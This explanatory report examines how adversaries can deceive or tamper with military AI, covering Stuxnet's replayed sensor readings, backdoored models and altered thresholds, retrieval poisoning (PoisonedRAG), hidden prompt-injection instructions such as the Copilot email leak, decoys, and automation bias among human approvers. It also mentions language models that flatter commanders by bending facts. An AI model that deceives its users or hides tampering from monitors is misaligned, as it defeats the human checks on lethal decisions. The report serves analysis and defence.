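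The German security specialist Ralph Langner spent three years analysing the Stuxnet worm. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), he distinguishes an earlier attack, which raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, from a later one, which changed their speed.

In the earlier attack, Stuxnet's code sat between the sensors and the plant's control program. It waited for a particular combination of conditions, recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while the sabotage ran. The control program kept working, but its readings no longer reflected what was happening in the centrifuges, so it could not detect the sabotage and correct for it. The operators' screens and the software alarms used the same false readings, so they also indicated that the plant was running normally.

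A suspicious engineer might have noticed the replay, because real sensor readings fluctuate slightly and never repeat exactly. A looped 21-second recording repeats about 171 times an hour.

### How much damage did it do?

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet took out about 1,000 centrifuges, but the evidence is indirect. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. That section had 2,952 centrifuges.

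Up to 10 percent of centrifuges of this type broke each year anyway. In that section, normal breakage would be about 300 a year, so losing 1,000 in a few months would be far outside the usual range. But the whole plant had roughly 9,000 centrifuges, so the same loss was not much more than Iran might expect to replace in an ordinary year.

Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme differ more widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, though some experts were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the evidence of damage was inconclusive and that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period. The operation could still have caused a delay if capacity grew less than Iran had planned, but the officials had an interest in calling it a success.

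### What carries over to a weapon

An intruder would not need a live link to a drone, just as Stuxnet's makers did not need one to the plant. The plant's alarms failed because they depended on readings that Stuxnet had falsified. A drone's safety checks could fail for the same reason if they use the same camera feed as its detector.

Simple replay would work less well on a drone, because the view from a moving aircraft should change whenever it moves. Suppose an intruder replays a picture in which the target is left of centre. The drone turns left, the picture stays the same, and the drone turns left again. It would miss its target, but somebody might notice it flying in circles. To be convincing, the intruder would have to generate false pictures that responded to every turn. A fixed radar pointed at an empty sky is more like the plant, since an old recording could look right for hours.

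Langner describes Stuxnet as aimed at "one specific, unique target", and its makers evidently knew the plant in detail. Armed forces buy many copies of the same weapon, so one alteration might work on all of them, and an enemy might capture a copy to study. But the software changes from version to version. Timing is also harder with a missile than it was for Stuxnet, which could wear down machines that ran for months. A missile flies once, so the change has to take effect on that flight.

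### Five things an intruder could alter

An intruder who reaches a weapon's software, or the computers that prepare it for a mission, could interfere with the AI in several places.

| What changes | Possible result | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It misses one kind of vehicle, or any vehicle with a chosen mark | Comparison with a trusted copy |
| A threshold | The software discards correct detections or accepts doubtful ones | An ordinary test, or a check of the settings |
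| A map or target library | The weapon goes to the wrong place or fails to recognise a ship | Comparison with an independent source |
| The sensor feed | The model analyses a false scene | Disagreement with a separate sensor |
| The operator's display | A person sees something other than what the machine is doing | A second display with its own data link |

Changing a threshold takes the least skill. If the detector gives a truck a score of 0.91 and the threshold is 0.5, the software reports the truck. If an intruder raises the threshold to 0.95, the software discards the truck, even though the model still works correctly. But the change affects every object the detector looks for, so a routine test would probably reveal it.

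Changing the model can be far more selective, as with a backdoor, but it takes more preparation. The altered model has to run on the weapon's hardware and perform normally in tests. Defenders can compare the file's digital fingerprint, a short number computed from its entire contents, with that of the approved version. This reveals a later substitution unless the intruder also controls the check, but it can't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the military approved it.

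Target libraries are more exposed because they need updating as enemy equipment changes. The US Navy's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile flies to an initial point by GPS and then uses its own sensors to locate a ship. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says an upgrade in development will improve the missile's target library. The Navy looked for cyber vulnerabilities in the current version in May 2025 and planned a simulated attack to follow. The testing office did not yet have enough data to judge how well the missile would survive a cyberattack.

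An intruder with access to the sensor feed could edit the images before the detector receives them. The edits wouldn't have to be printed or withstand changes in altitude and sunlight, so they would avoid the digital-to-physical gap that weakened RAND's printed patches.

### Why theft can matter as much as sabotage

An intruder can also copy the model without changing anything, so the weapon performs as before and comparing files would not reveal the theft. With the model's parameters, an attacker who was limited to black-box methods can use white-box ones, computing a patch against the real detector instead of a substitute. Stolen training data also helps, because the attacker can use it to train a close imitation of the model. Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to prioritize protecting both.

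Knowing the model made only a modest difference in RAND's small experiment, but patches designed for one detector often lost much of their effect on another. A stolen copy may be even more useful against a learned policy, since the programs that beat KataGo trained against a copy of it.

A vision model is also small enough to steal easily. YOLOv3 has about 62 million parameters, which take up roughly 250 megabytes at four bytes each, so it would fit on almost any USB drive.

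Zhang and colleagues concluded that keeping spare models in case one is stolen generally does more harm than good, because each model learns from only its own part of the training data and is weaker as a result. The defender also has to find out about the theft before switching to another model.

### What testers found inside American weapons

The best public evidence on what intruders could do inside weapons comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017. Nearly all the major weapon programmes that underwent operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could compromise their missions.

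In one case, two testers got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time and manipulate the system. One team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes, about the size of 400 copies of the object-detection model YOLOv3.

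Operators often failed to notice the testers. One test team worked for several weeks without being detected, and another went undiscovered even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted a system, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test, the intrusion alarm worked, but operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red.

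Some programme officials thought their weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct internet connection. GAO pointed out that attackers can get in through radio and radar receivers. One system kept out remote attackers but not visitors with physical access or insiders. That is a serious weakness for an air-gapped system, which relies on controlling who and what gets near it.

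These findings are old and concern weapons then in development, whose makers could fix the faults before fielding them, though they did not always do so. In one case, only one of 20 known vulnerabilities had been corrected by the next test. Some programme officials also objected that testers received more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations replied that a real adversary could spend months or years on a system, while most tests lasted days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The tests also tended to use fairly basic methods, so they probably missed some weaknesses.

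### Has security improved?

The newest results are somewhat better, but the sample is small. DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. If the true rate were still about 30 percent, six or more of 12 systems would pass about one time in eight. Survivability also covers threats such as missiles and jamming, but cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason systems fell short.

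The office also noted that the Pentagon's red teams, which are authorised to attack its systems, were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. But physical security remained a problem. Testers carried out nine missions to see whether getting into a secure building would help an attacker reach its computers, and at multiple sites they found weaknesses that would help.

Testing of AI is at an earlier stage. The office's cyber assessment programme lists 72 events for the year, and only one is specifically an assessment of AI, though others may have included systems with AI on board. The programme was still developing ways to evaluate AI and to attack it realistically, and it held three working groups on the methods and tools that testers need. The Pentagon's research and engineering office also describes the tools as "still emerging" in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial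 Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

Many weapon programmes also leave cyber testing until late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes than in the previous year had completed key cyber assessments before the milestones those assessments were meant to inform. Among programmes on a faster track for prototypes and early fielding, 4 of 19 had done the recommended assessments or planned to do them in time, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Two key cyber tests of the B-52 bomber's new radar are scheduled for after production starts, when faults are harder to fix.

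Independent oversight has shrunk as well. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO found the testing office had removed 90 programmes from its oversight list after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered changes at the office. The article gives the size of the list as 173 in May 2025, before the removals, but the office's own report gives that figure for the end of September. The lower staffing may matter more than the exact count, because GAO found, according to Legis1, that it had limited the office's capacity to oversee tests, and employees feared that weapons could reach troops with unresolved problems.

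The public may also find it harder to follow the results. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, reports that the Pentagon removed links to the office's annual reports, citing operational security, though the files stayed online.

### Would an intruder bother with the AI?

Zhang and colleagues at RAND point out that an enemy inside a military network could subtly manipulate the data that an AI system uses, but could also launch "more-destructive attacks". Somebody able to edit a drone's camera feed might also be able to erase its software, and so might see little reason to fool its detector. The team made this point to explain why it studied physical attacks, and did not compare subtle manipulation with destructive attacks.

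The drawback of destruction, for an intruder, is that people notice it. A unit can switch to a backup and start repairs when its screens go blank, but it may keep relying on a system that misses enemy vehicles if the screens look normal. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure to an attack on AI takes days to weeks and that installing a software update takes hours. But the time needed to detect the attack is "highly variable" and depends partly on luck, and subtle manipulation makes it longer.

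Stuxnet supports this up to a point. Langner argues that nobody would have discovered the stealthier attack without the cruder one that followed. That is impossible to prove, but it suggests that the known cases of sabotage overrepresent the careless ones. In tests that GAO reviewed, operators mistook a forced reboot for an ordinary crash, which also weakens the contrast between subtle and destructive attacks.

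Waiting is risky for the attacker, however. If a force updates its software every three months, and each update has a one-in-five chance of overwriting the alteration, the alteration has only a 17 percent chance of lasting two years. An intruder without a way back in could not check whether it was still there. Destructive code can also lie dormant until a war starts, so subtle manipulation has an advantage over it only after that, while the victim still trusts the system.

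RAND's objection is therefore strongest when an enemy wants to disable a force at once. A subtle change makes more sense for a narrower aim, such as keeping one class of ship hidden through the first days of a war. Even then, altering a target library would often be easier than altering a neural network and could have much the same effect.

There appears to be no public case of an intruder crossing an air gap and altering an AI model in a weapon. In the best-documented breaches of isolated military networks, either intruders stole documents or malware spread by accident. Stuxnet did change how centrifuges behaved, but their controllers used no AI. As with poisoned models, the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

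## Does human approval stop a manipulated system?

A person who must approve each strike can stop a manipulated recommendation if it looks wrong, or if they have another source and the time to check it. With a decision-support system, though, most of what that person sees has already passed through the software.

### What the approver sees

The American data company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to sort drone footage. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Users can ask for a list of one type of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. For each target, Maven suggests which unit should strike, with which weapon and from which direction. After a strike, it can process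 damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. A large language model, originally Anthropic's Claude, scans and summarises documents for it, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders once had to consult eight or nine systems and now need only one. That saves time, but commanders who consulted separate systems could also see when the data conflicted. If software merges the data first, the commander may never learn of the conflict. An analyst can presumably still open the original image or report, so noticing a conflict depends largely on whether anyone has time to check.

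The language model inside the system may also change, and tests of how easily an adversary can mislead one model are weak evidence about its successor. Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts in February 2026, and that eight months later it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

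### Several reports from one source

An enemy can feed the system false material of the kind it normally collects, such as a decoy, staged radio traffic or a planted informant's report. Software that combines sources treats agreement between them as a sign of truth, and agreement is easy to misjudge. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a building is a command post, and each report is four times as likely to arrive if it is one as if it isn't. After *n* independent reports,

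$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times 4^{\,n}$$

In a simple example, a claim starts with a 10 percent chance of being true. One report raises the chance to 31 percent, and three independent reports raise it to 88 percent. But if all three repeat the same informant, the second and third add nothing, and the chance is still 31 percent. Intelligence agencies call this circular reporting, and it misled people long before AI. Software makes it harder to spot if the approver sees "88 percent" without seeing where the reports came from.

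### Records the software looks up

Decision-support systems also search stored records as they work. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, one that could seriously affect civilian uses of data too. Unlike training-time poisoning, a false record leaves the model unchanged. The error takes effect as soon as a query retrieves the record, and the owner can fix it without retraining the model, provided somebody finds it.

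Language models often get such records through retrieval, in which software picks the few stored passages that best match a question and gives them to the model. In 2024 Wei Zou and colleagues published PoisonedRAG, an attack on retrieval. For each question they wanted answered wrongly, they added five false passages to a collection of millions, and the model gave their chosen answer about 90 percent of the time. The size of the collection gave little protection because the model reads only the passages that the search returns. The attacker needs a way to add text and a good idea of what the user will ask. Adding text is much easier on the open web than in a classified database.

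*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 requests for proposals that China's military published in 2023 and 2024. In some of them, the military sought software that would analyse news, social media and business data to forecast unrest and political tension. Anyone who can publish online could try to mislead such a system. The requests are weak evidence of what the military now uses, because they show what it wanted to buy and most had small budgets.

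### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it has to read as one stream of text, with no reliable separation between them. It may therefore follow an instruction planted in a document, such as one to leave a particular site out of its summary. A human reader may miss the instruction if the letters are tiny or match the background. The US standards institute, NIST, calls this indirect prompt injection in its taxonomy.

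Hidden instructions have worked on commercial software. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. Similar instructions might reach a military system through a captured file or a foreign news report. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, gave an early warning that adversaries could easily manipulate commercial models in military use (Defense One, 2024). There is no publicly confirmed case of hidden instructions misleading a targeting system.

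The damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it only writes summaries, the satellite image beside the summary is still accurate, and an approver who looks at both may notice that they conflict. A model that can also edit a target list could do harm before anyone reads its summary.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Published accounts describe a failure of American intelligence records, not enemy tampering. The case still shows what happened when people reviewed a target using false information.

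The school's site had once been part of a military base. An American analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. According to the New York Times, the imagery they used was seven years old. A US official told CNN, in a story KEYT carried, that the failures went back years and involved several layers.

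There is good evidence that outdated records contributed to the strike, but not that an AI model did. Klare describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had been on an AI-generated target list, but also says it is unclear whether AI played a role. Albergotti's sources think the compound was on a list that US Central Command had built up over decades, and officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. An article in Lawfare says that bad data probably led to the strike and warns that AI can spread the effects of bad data faster.

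Human review was supposed to catch this kind of error. Military lawyers examine Central Command's target list, and reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. But a reviewer could find this only by comparing old and new images or searching outside the database. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

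Adding reviewers does little if they all rely on the same record. Let *c* be the share of errors that come from a source all the reviewers trust, *m* the chance that one reviewer misses any other error, and *n* the number of reviewers working independently. The share of errors that get through is

$$c+(1-c)\,m^{\,n}$$

If half the errors come from a source that all the reviewers rely on, and each reviewer independently misses one in five of the rest, a single reviewer lets through 60 percent of the errors and three reviewers let through 50.4 percent, and adding more reviewers can't bring the figure below 50 percent.

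Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. That would probably have helped at Minab. An enemy could then use fake listings to deceive the check, for example by making a missile depot look like a school. But this would usually cause a delay or a missed target, which is much less harmful than striking a civilian site by mistake.

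### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Psychologists call people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it on 80 students in a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right, and all had gauges they knew were accurate. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students with the aid missed it 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without one. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed the aid about 65 percent of the time.

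Experience doesn't reliably prevent this. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had reported a year earlier that airline pilots in a simulator shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, even though their other instruments showed no fire.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated targeting decisions in two experiments published in 2024, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to identify one of them as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire on it. A robot offered its opinion, which was actually random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to little more than half. The task was deliberately hard and gave participants nothing to check the advice against, so changing their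 answers was not entirely unreasonable. An officer who could check the advice against a second source might do better.

A little knowledge of AI may make people more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with some knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The sample represented the general public, and few published experiments have tested serving officers who approve strikes.

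Some remedies have partly worked. In later experiments by Skitka's team, students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but not how many problems they missed when the aid gave no alert. Putting two people on the task instead of one reduced neither kind of error.

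In a 2007 simulation of battlefield targeting, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman found that wrong advice from an automated aid did more harm when the aid was more reliable overall. At that higher reliability, wrong advice also did more harm when the aid recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. An adversary who interferes rarely may therefore benefit from the system's good record. These experiments all used mistakes and random advice, whereas a deceiver would choose a plausible-looking error, so the laboratory figures could understate how often an approver would accept it.

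### When approval works

Human approval is most likely to stop a manipulated system when the person has information the system lacks. A commander might remember that an enemy unit left a village last week, or ask a drone crew to check the village again. The enemy then has to fool the software and also make the result believable to that person. That rules out many crude deceptions, but approval can't help when the detector misses a vehicle.

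Enough reviewers working at the same time could check targets properly even at the pace of the Iran war, which critics often cite as proof that review had become a formality. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. One thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds, but each review can take longer than that. If a proper check takes half an hour, 1,000 checks take 500 hours, which a team with 21 people on duty around the clock could finish in a day. Staff can also check fixed targets long before a war, as they were supposed to at Minab.

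So volume is partly a staffing problem, and the staffing looks poor. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who say that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Moving targets are even harder to check because nobody can review them days ahead.

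The most troubling reported case is Israel's use of Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. *AI is a bureaucratic technology* quotes a +972 Magazine report, based on sources inside the military, that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence and often acted as a "rubber stamp". Some of the magazine's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military disputes this and says its analysts check targets independently. If the sources are right, officers who spent 20 seconds on a target would have caught almost no manipulation, because they had no time to consult anything except the screen.

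Some uses of AI leave no time for human approval. A US Air Force special operations commander credited AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. That probably saves lives, but a false warning would reach them just as fast.

Extra time does not help an approver if every source on the screen is corrupt. At Natanz, Stuxnet had falsified the readings behind the engineers' displays, so studying them for longer would not have helped. Testing the model alone therefore reveals little about whether approval works. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) proposes judging people, data, models and interfaces together by how well they suit the conditions in which a force will use them. For manipulation, that would mean giving approvers some false recommendations in an exercise and counting how many they reject.

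### Officers who have to overrule the machine

Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the Chinese military's official newspaper, PLA Daily, called for action against AI models that bend facts to suit their users. Such a model could confirm a choice the commander had already made and leave out the alternatives. The commander's approval would then be nearly worthless as a check, because the model would only be repeating the commander's own opinion. An enemy who knew what the commander expected could exploit this by planting a little evidence to support it.

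China's government has repeatedly said that AI should not replace human decisions on the battlefield. Yet Probasco and colleagues find that its military values decision-support systems partly for their potential to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers. The officers who need the most help are probably the least able to tell when the software is wrong, and a junior officer may also find it risky to reject a recommendation that superiors trust.

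IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from an American policy institute, recommends training for operators and commanders, along with clear human accountability. The experiments with students give both ideas some support. But training only with a system that works will teach officers to agree with it.

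## What has deception done to autonomous systems in exercises and war?

Public evidence that deception works on military AI comes from a few tests and exercises, and from combat reports whose sources often have something to gain. In a staged test, the organisers know what was in front of the sensor and can compare it with the software's output. An exercise adds an opponent who is trying to win, but the armed forces that run it choose what to publish. Combat is the most realistic setting but usually the least informative, because neither side knows everything that happened and both mainly publish their successes.

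### Marines against a detector

In a staged test, eight US Marines evaded a detector from Squad X, a programme by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to help infantry squads sense people approaching. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. The Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to give it training data. On the seventh day, all eight managed to reach and touch the robot without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

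The model had been trained on people walking, and it failed to detect people who moved or looked different, a problem researchers call distributional shift. The Marines did not need to know anything about its parameters to fool it. A human guard would probably have noticed a box crossing open ground with Marines giggling inside.

By the earlier calculation for runs of failures, eight successes out of eight are still compatible with a detector that catches up to 31 percent of such attempts, or 39 percent if each pair counts as one trial. The account also lacks a control figure for how often the detector caught Marines who simply walked towards it.

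Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre the story. An official has little reason to invent a failure by his own agency, though such an entertaining story may have been exaggerated in retelling. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since. A cardboard box may no longer fool a detector, but a model can still fail on behaviour missing from its training data.

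### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

A Chinese exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert tested AI-assisted targeting against an opponent who fought back. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the Blue side attacked the Red side's artillery in the dark and appeared to destroy it. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers called a halt because Blue had already lost more than half of its firing units.

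The Red commander explained that he had spread decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified them as real. Blue wasted its fire and revealed the positions of its guns.

It is unclear how much the AI contributed to this. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes a US Army exercise in which a unit of the 10th Mountain Division used inflatable guns and false radio signals to provoke its opponents into firing and revealing themselves. There is no sign that AI had chosen the targets, and gunners without AI can fall for the same trick. AI might make the trick more effective if software speeds up the decision to fire and leaves less time to send a drone for a closer look, but neither exercise tested that.

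The Zhurihe account also depends on the winning commander's explanation of his own plan. Defense One gives no date for the exercise and doesn't say what the AI did. The article warns that the United States risks a "deception gap", and that argument is stronger if Chinese deception works well.

### China's plan to attack data, algorithms and computing power

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), treats an enemy's AI as a set of targets. PLA Daily divides them into the data the AI relies on, the algorithms that interpret the data and the computing power that runs them.

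According to Defense One, attacks on data include feeding the enemy junk or corrupted examples and changing how a vehicle appears to sensors. Coatings and emitters can give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another, and even its engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs to exploit what a model has learned, for instance by sending it on fruitless searches. Missile or cyber strikes on data centres and links, which the PLA calls "hard kill", can reduce an enemy's computing power. "Soft kill" floods the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to tie up the enemy's processors.

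PLA Daily argued that the most reliable way to "break intelligence" is to attack all three at once. One likely reason is that a force needs each to repair the others. If a detector starts to miss disguised vehicles, its owner can retrain it, but only with clean examples and spare computing power.

Decoys can also use up computing power, even if the model rejects them. Suppose a processor takes 50 milliseconds to examine an object. With five vehicles in view, it can check each one four times a second. If the enemy adds 95 decoys, the processor can check each vehicle only once every five seconds, and a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in that time.

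The PLA has put some of this into training. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart. PLA Daily has called for simulations in which commanders practise spotting and overruling bad advice from their own AI. Chinese companies sell products that fit the doctrine, including a full-size inflatable radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts and camouflage that works against radar and heat sensors. Much of this equipment would also be useful against human observers.

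China's military has studied the war in Ukraine for lessons on hiding. In *Analysis of reconnaissance surveillance and camouflage countermeasures applications in the Russian-Ukrainian conflict*, a paper from a PLA unit, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call camouflage an effective way to help military targets survive under constant surveillance. Pei and Shi (2026), of China's National Defence University, predicted in January that contests between algorithms would become more important. These writings are good evidence of what the PLA wants its officers to prepare for, but they don't reliably show what its units can do.

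### How jamming led to guidance without a radio link

The war in Ukraine gives the clearest evidence of how an enemy's countermeasures have changed autonomous systems. The most important countermeasure was jamming the radio link between pilot and drone, which can end an attack by cutting off a first-person-view (FPV) drone's video or steering commands. A Forbes article summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* reported that jamming brought down at least half of FPV drones before they reached a target.

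Machine vision lets a drone finish an attack without its link to the pilot. The pilot selects a target while the link still works, and a tracker then guides the drone to it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) says Ukraine developed this technology in response to Russian jamming and electronic reconnaissance. Russia first used machine vision on its Lancet-3 loitering munition in mid to late 2023.

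AI targeting spread slowly at first. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reported expert analysis that neither side had got it to work well enough for war. In March 2025 Breaking Defense reported that about 10,000 Ukrainian drones, or 0.5 percent, had AI guidance, though Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, the analyst behind the figure, cautioned that the true number might be much higher. By July 2026 Trench Art, a publication on military affairs, described AI guidance for the final approach as widespread. Small FPV drones got it on a large scale from 2025, and fixed-wing drones for medium-range strikes followed in 2026.

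The change is narrower than the term "AI drone" suggests. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones forward in Ukraine") (2026) reported in June that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch. Long-range drones must do more on their own. Ukraine's defence ministry says they can navigate by sight and recognise military equipment during the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

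Where the jamming starts also matters, because a drone must get close enough to lock on to its target before it loses contact with its pilot. In mid-2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company said that Russia was jamming along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected after launch. Another Ukrainian developer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. This is plausible because, at that distance, a six-metre truck would be only about four pixels wide in a 1,280-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 120-degree view.

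Forces have also got round jamming without AI. Russia and Ukraine both turned to drones that trail an optical fibre, which carries video and commands without radio. These drones were simple enough for Russia to make in large numbers while machine vision was still unreliable. Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate* (2026). Researchers attributed this to modernised satellite guidance.

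### Do drones with AI hit more often?

There are several figures on hit rates, but none comes from a controlled comparison.

| Source of the figure | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% | Not given |
| Drone maker, on one brigade | 20% | 80% |
| CSIS analyst, 2025 | Not given | Three to four times the usual rate |
| Commander of a National Guard drone unit | Not given | "Quite inconclusive" |

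The first figure comes from an unnamed official quoted in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, who said that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to that level under jamming. The drone maker Yaroslav Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent about the rise from 20 to 80 percent, a preliminary result from a brigade that uses his company's products, so he has an obvious interest in it. The National Guard commander had less to gain, but his unit had tested the technology only "a couple of times".

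A simple model shows what the maker's figure would require. Suppose the software only makes a difference when a drone loses its link after locking on. If *j* is the share of all drones to which this happens, and *g* is the chance that the software then hits the target, the gain in the hit rate is

$$H_{\text{AI}}-H_{\text{manual}}=j\,g$$

If the software helps only drones that lose their link after locking on, a gain of 60 percentage points means that at least 60 percent of the brigade's drones must have lost it, even if the software never missed. That is possible under heavy jamming, but it leaves little room for software errors. The share could be lower if the software also helped pilots who kept their connection, which it may well do when the target is moving.

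The CSIS estimate can't apply everywhere either, because a unit that already hits 30 percent of the time can't do four times better. Breaking Defense suggested that equipping half of Ukraine's drones with AI would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half of a fixed number of drones became four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise only 2.5 times, so most of the twelvefold increase would have to come from something else, such as more drones.

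Units that try a new product may also have better pilots, get help from the manufacturer or choose easier targets. It is unclear from the reports whether the hit rates include drones that failed before lock-on. AI guidance probably increases hits under jamming, since pilots and buyers have kept adopting it, but nobody outside the armed forces can say by how much. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot says his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance.

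### False locks and ordinary camouflage

There is much less evidence on how often these drones attack the wrong target. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War treats this as one of several reported glitches in the weapon's automatic lock. There is no sign that the vehicle's crew caused it. One video cannot show how often such errors happen, and a force that publishes combat footage has little reason to include its misses.

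Ukrainian users describe weaknesses in AI targeting that ordinary camouflage could exploit. The National Guard commander said a target had to be "highly distinguishable from the background" for the software to lock on. A drone pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with vehicles driving over uneven ground. Azhnyuk says his company's software can now follow vehicles through shadows and track soldiers hiding among trees. If it works as well for other units, that would remove part of the problem.

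Software that corrects a pilot's aim can also misdirect it. The pilot who hit the apparent tank said that his system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that it shifts his aim to a vehicle when he marks a point imprecisely. This helps when only one vehicle is nearby, but if a decoy is beside the real one, the software might select the one he didn't mean.

No public figures compare hit rates on decoys and real vehicles, or on camouflaged and bare vehicles. Armies can count the decoys they lose, but publishing the number would help the enemy recognise decoys.

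### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on their wings and fuselages. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* proposed that they were meant to confuse missiles that compare an infrared picture of the target with stored images. The tyres would break up each aircraft's outline, so the missile might not find a match.

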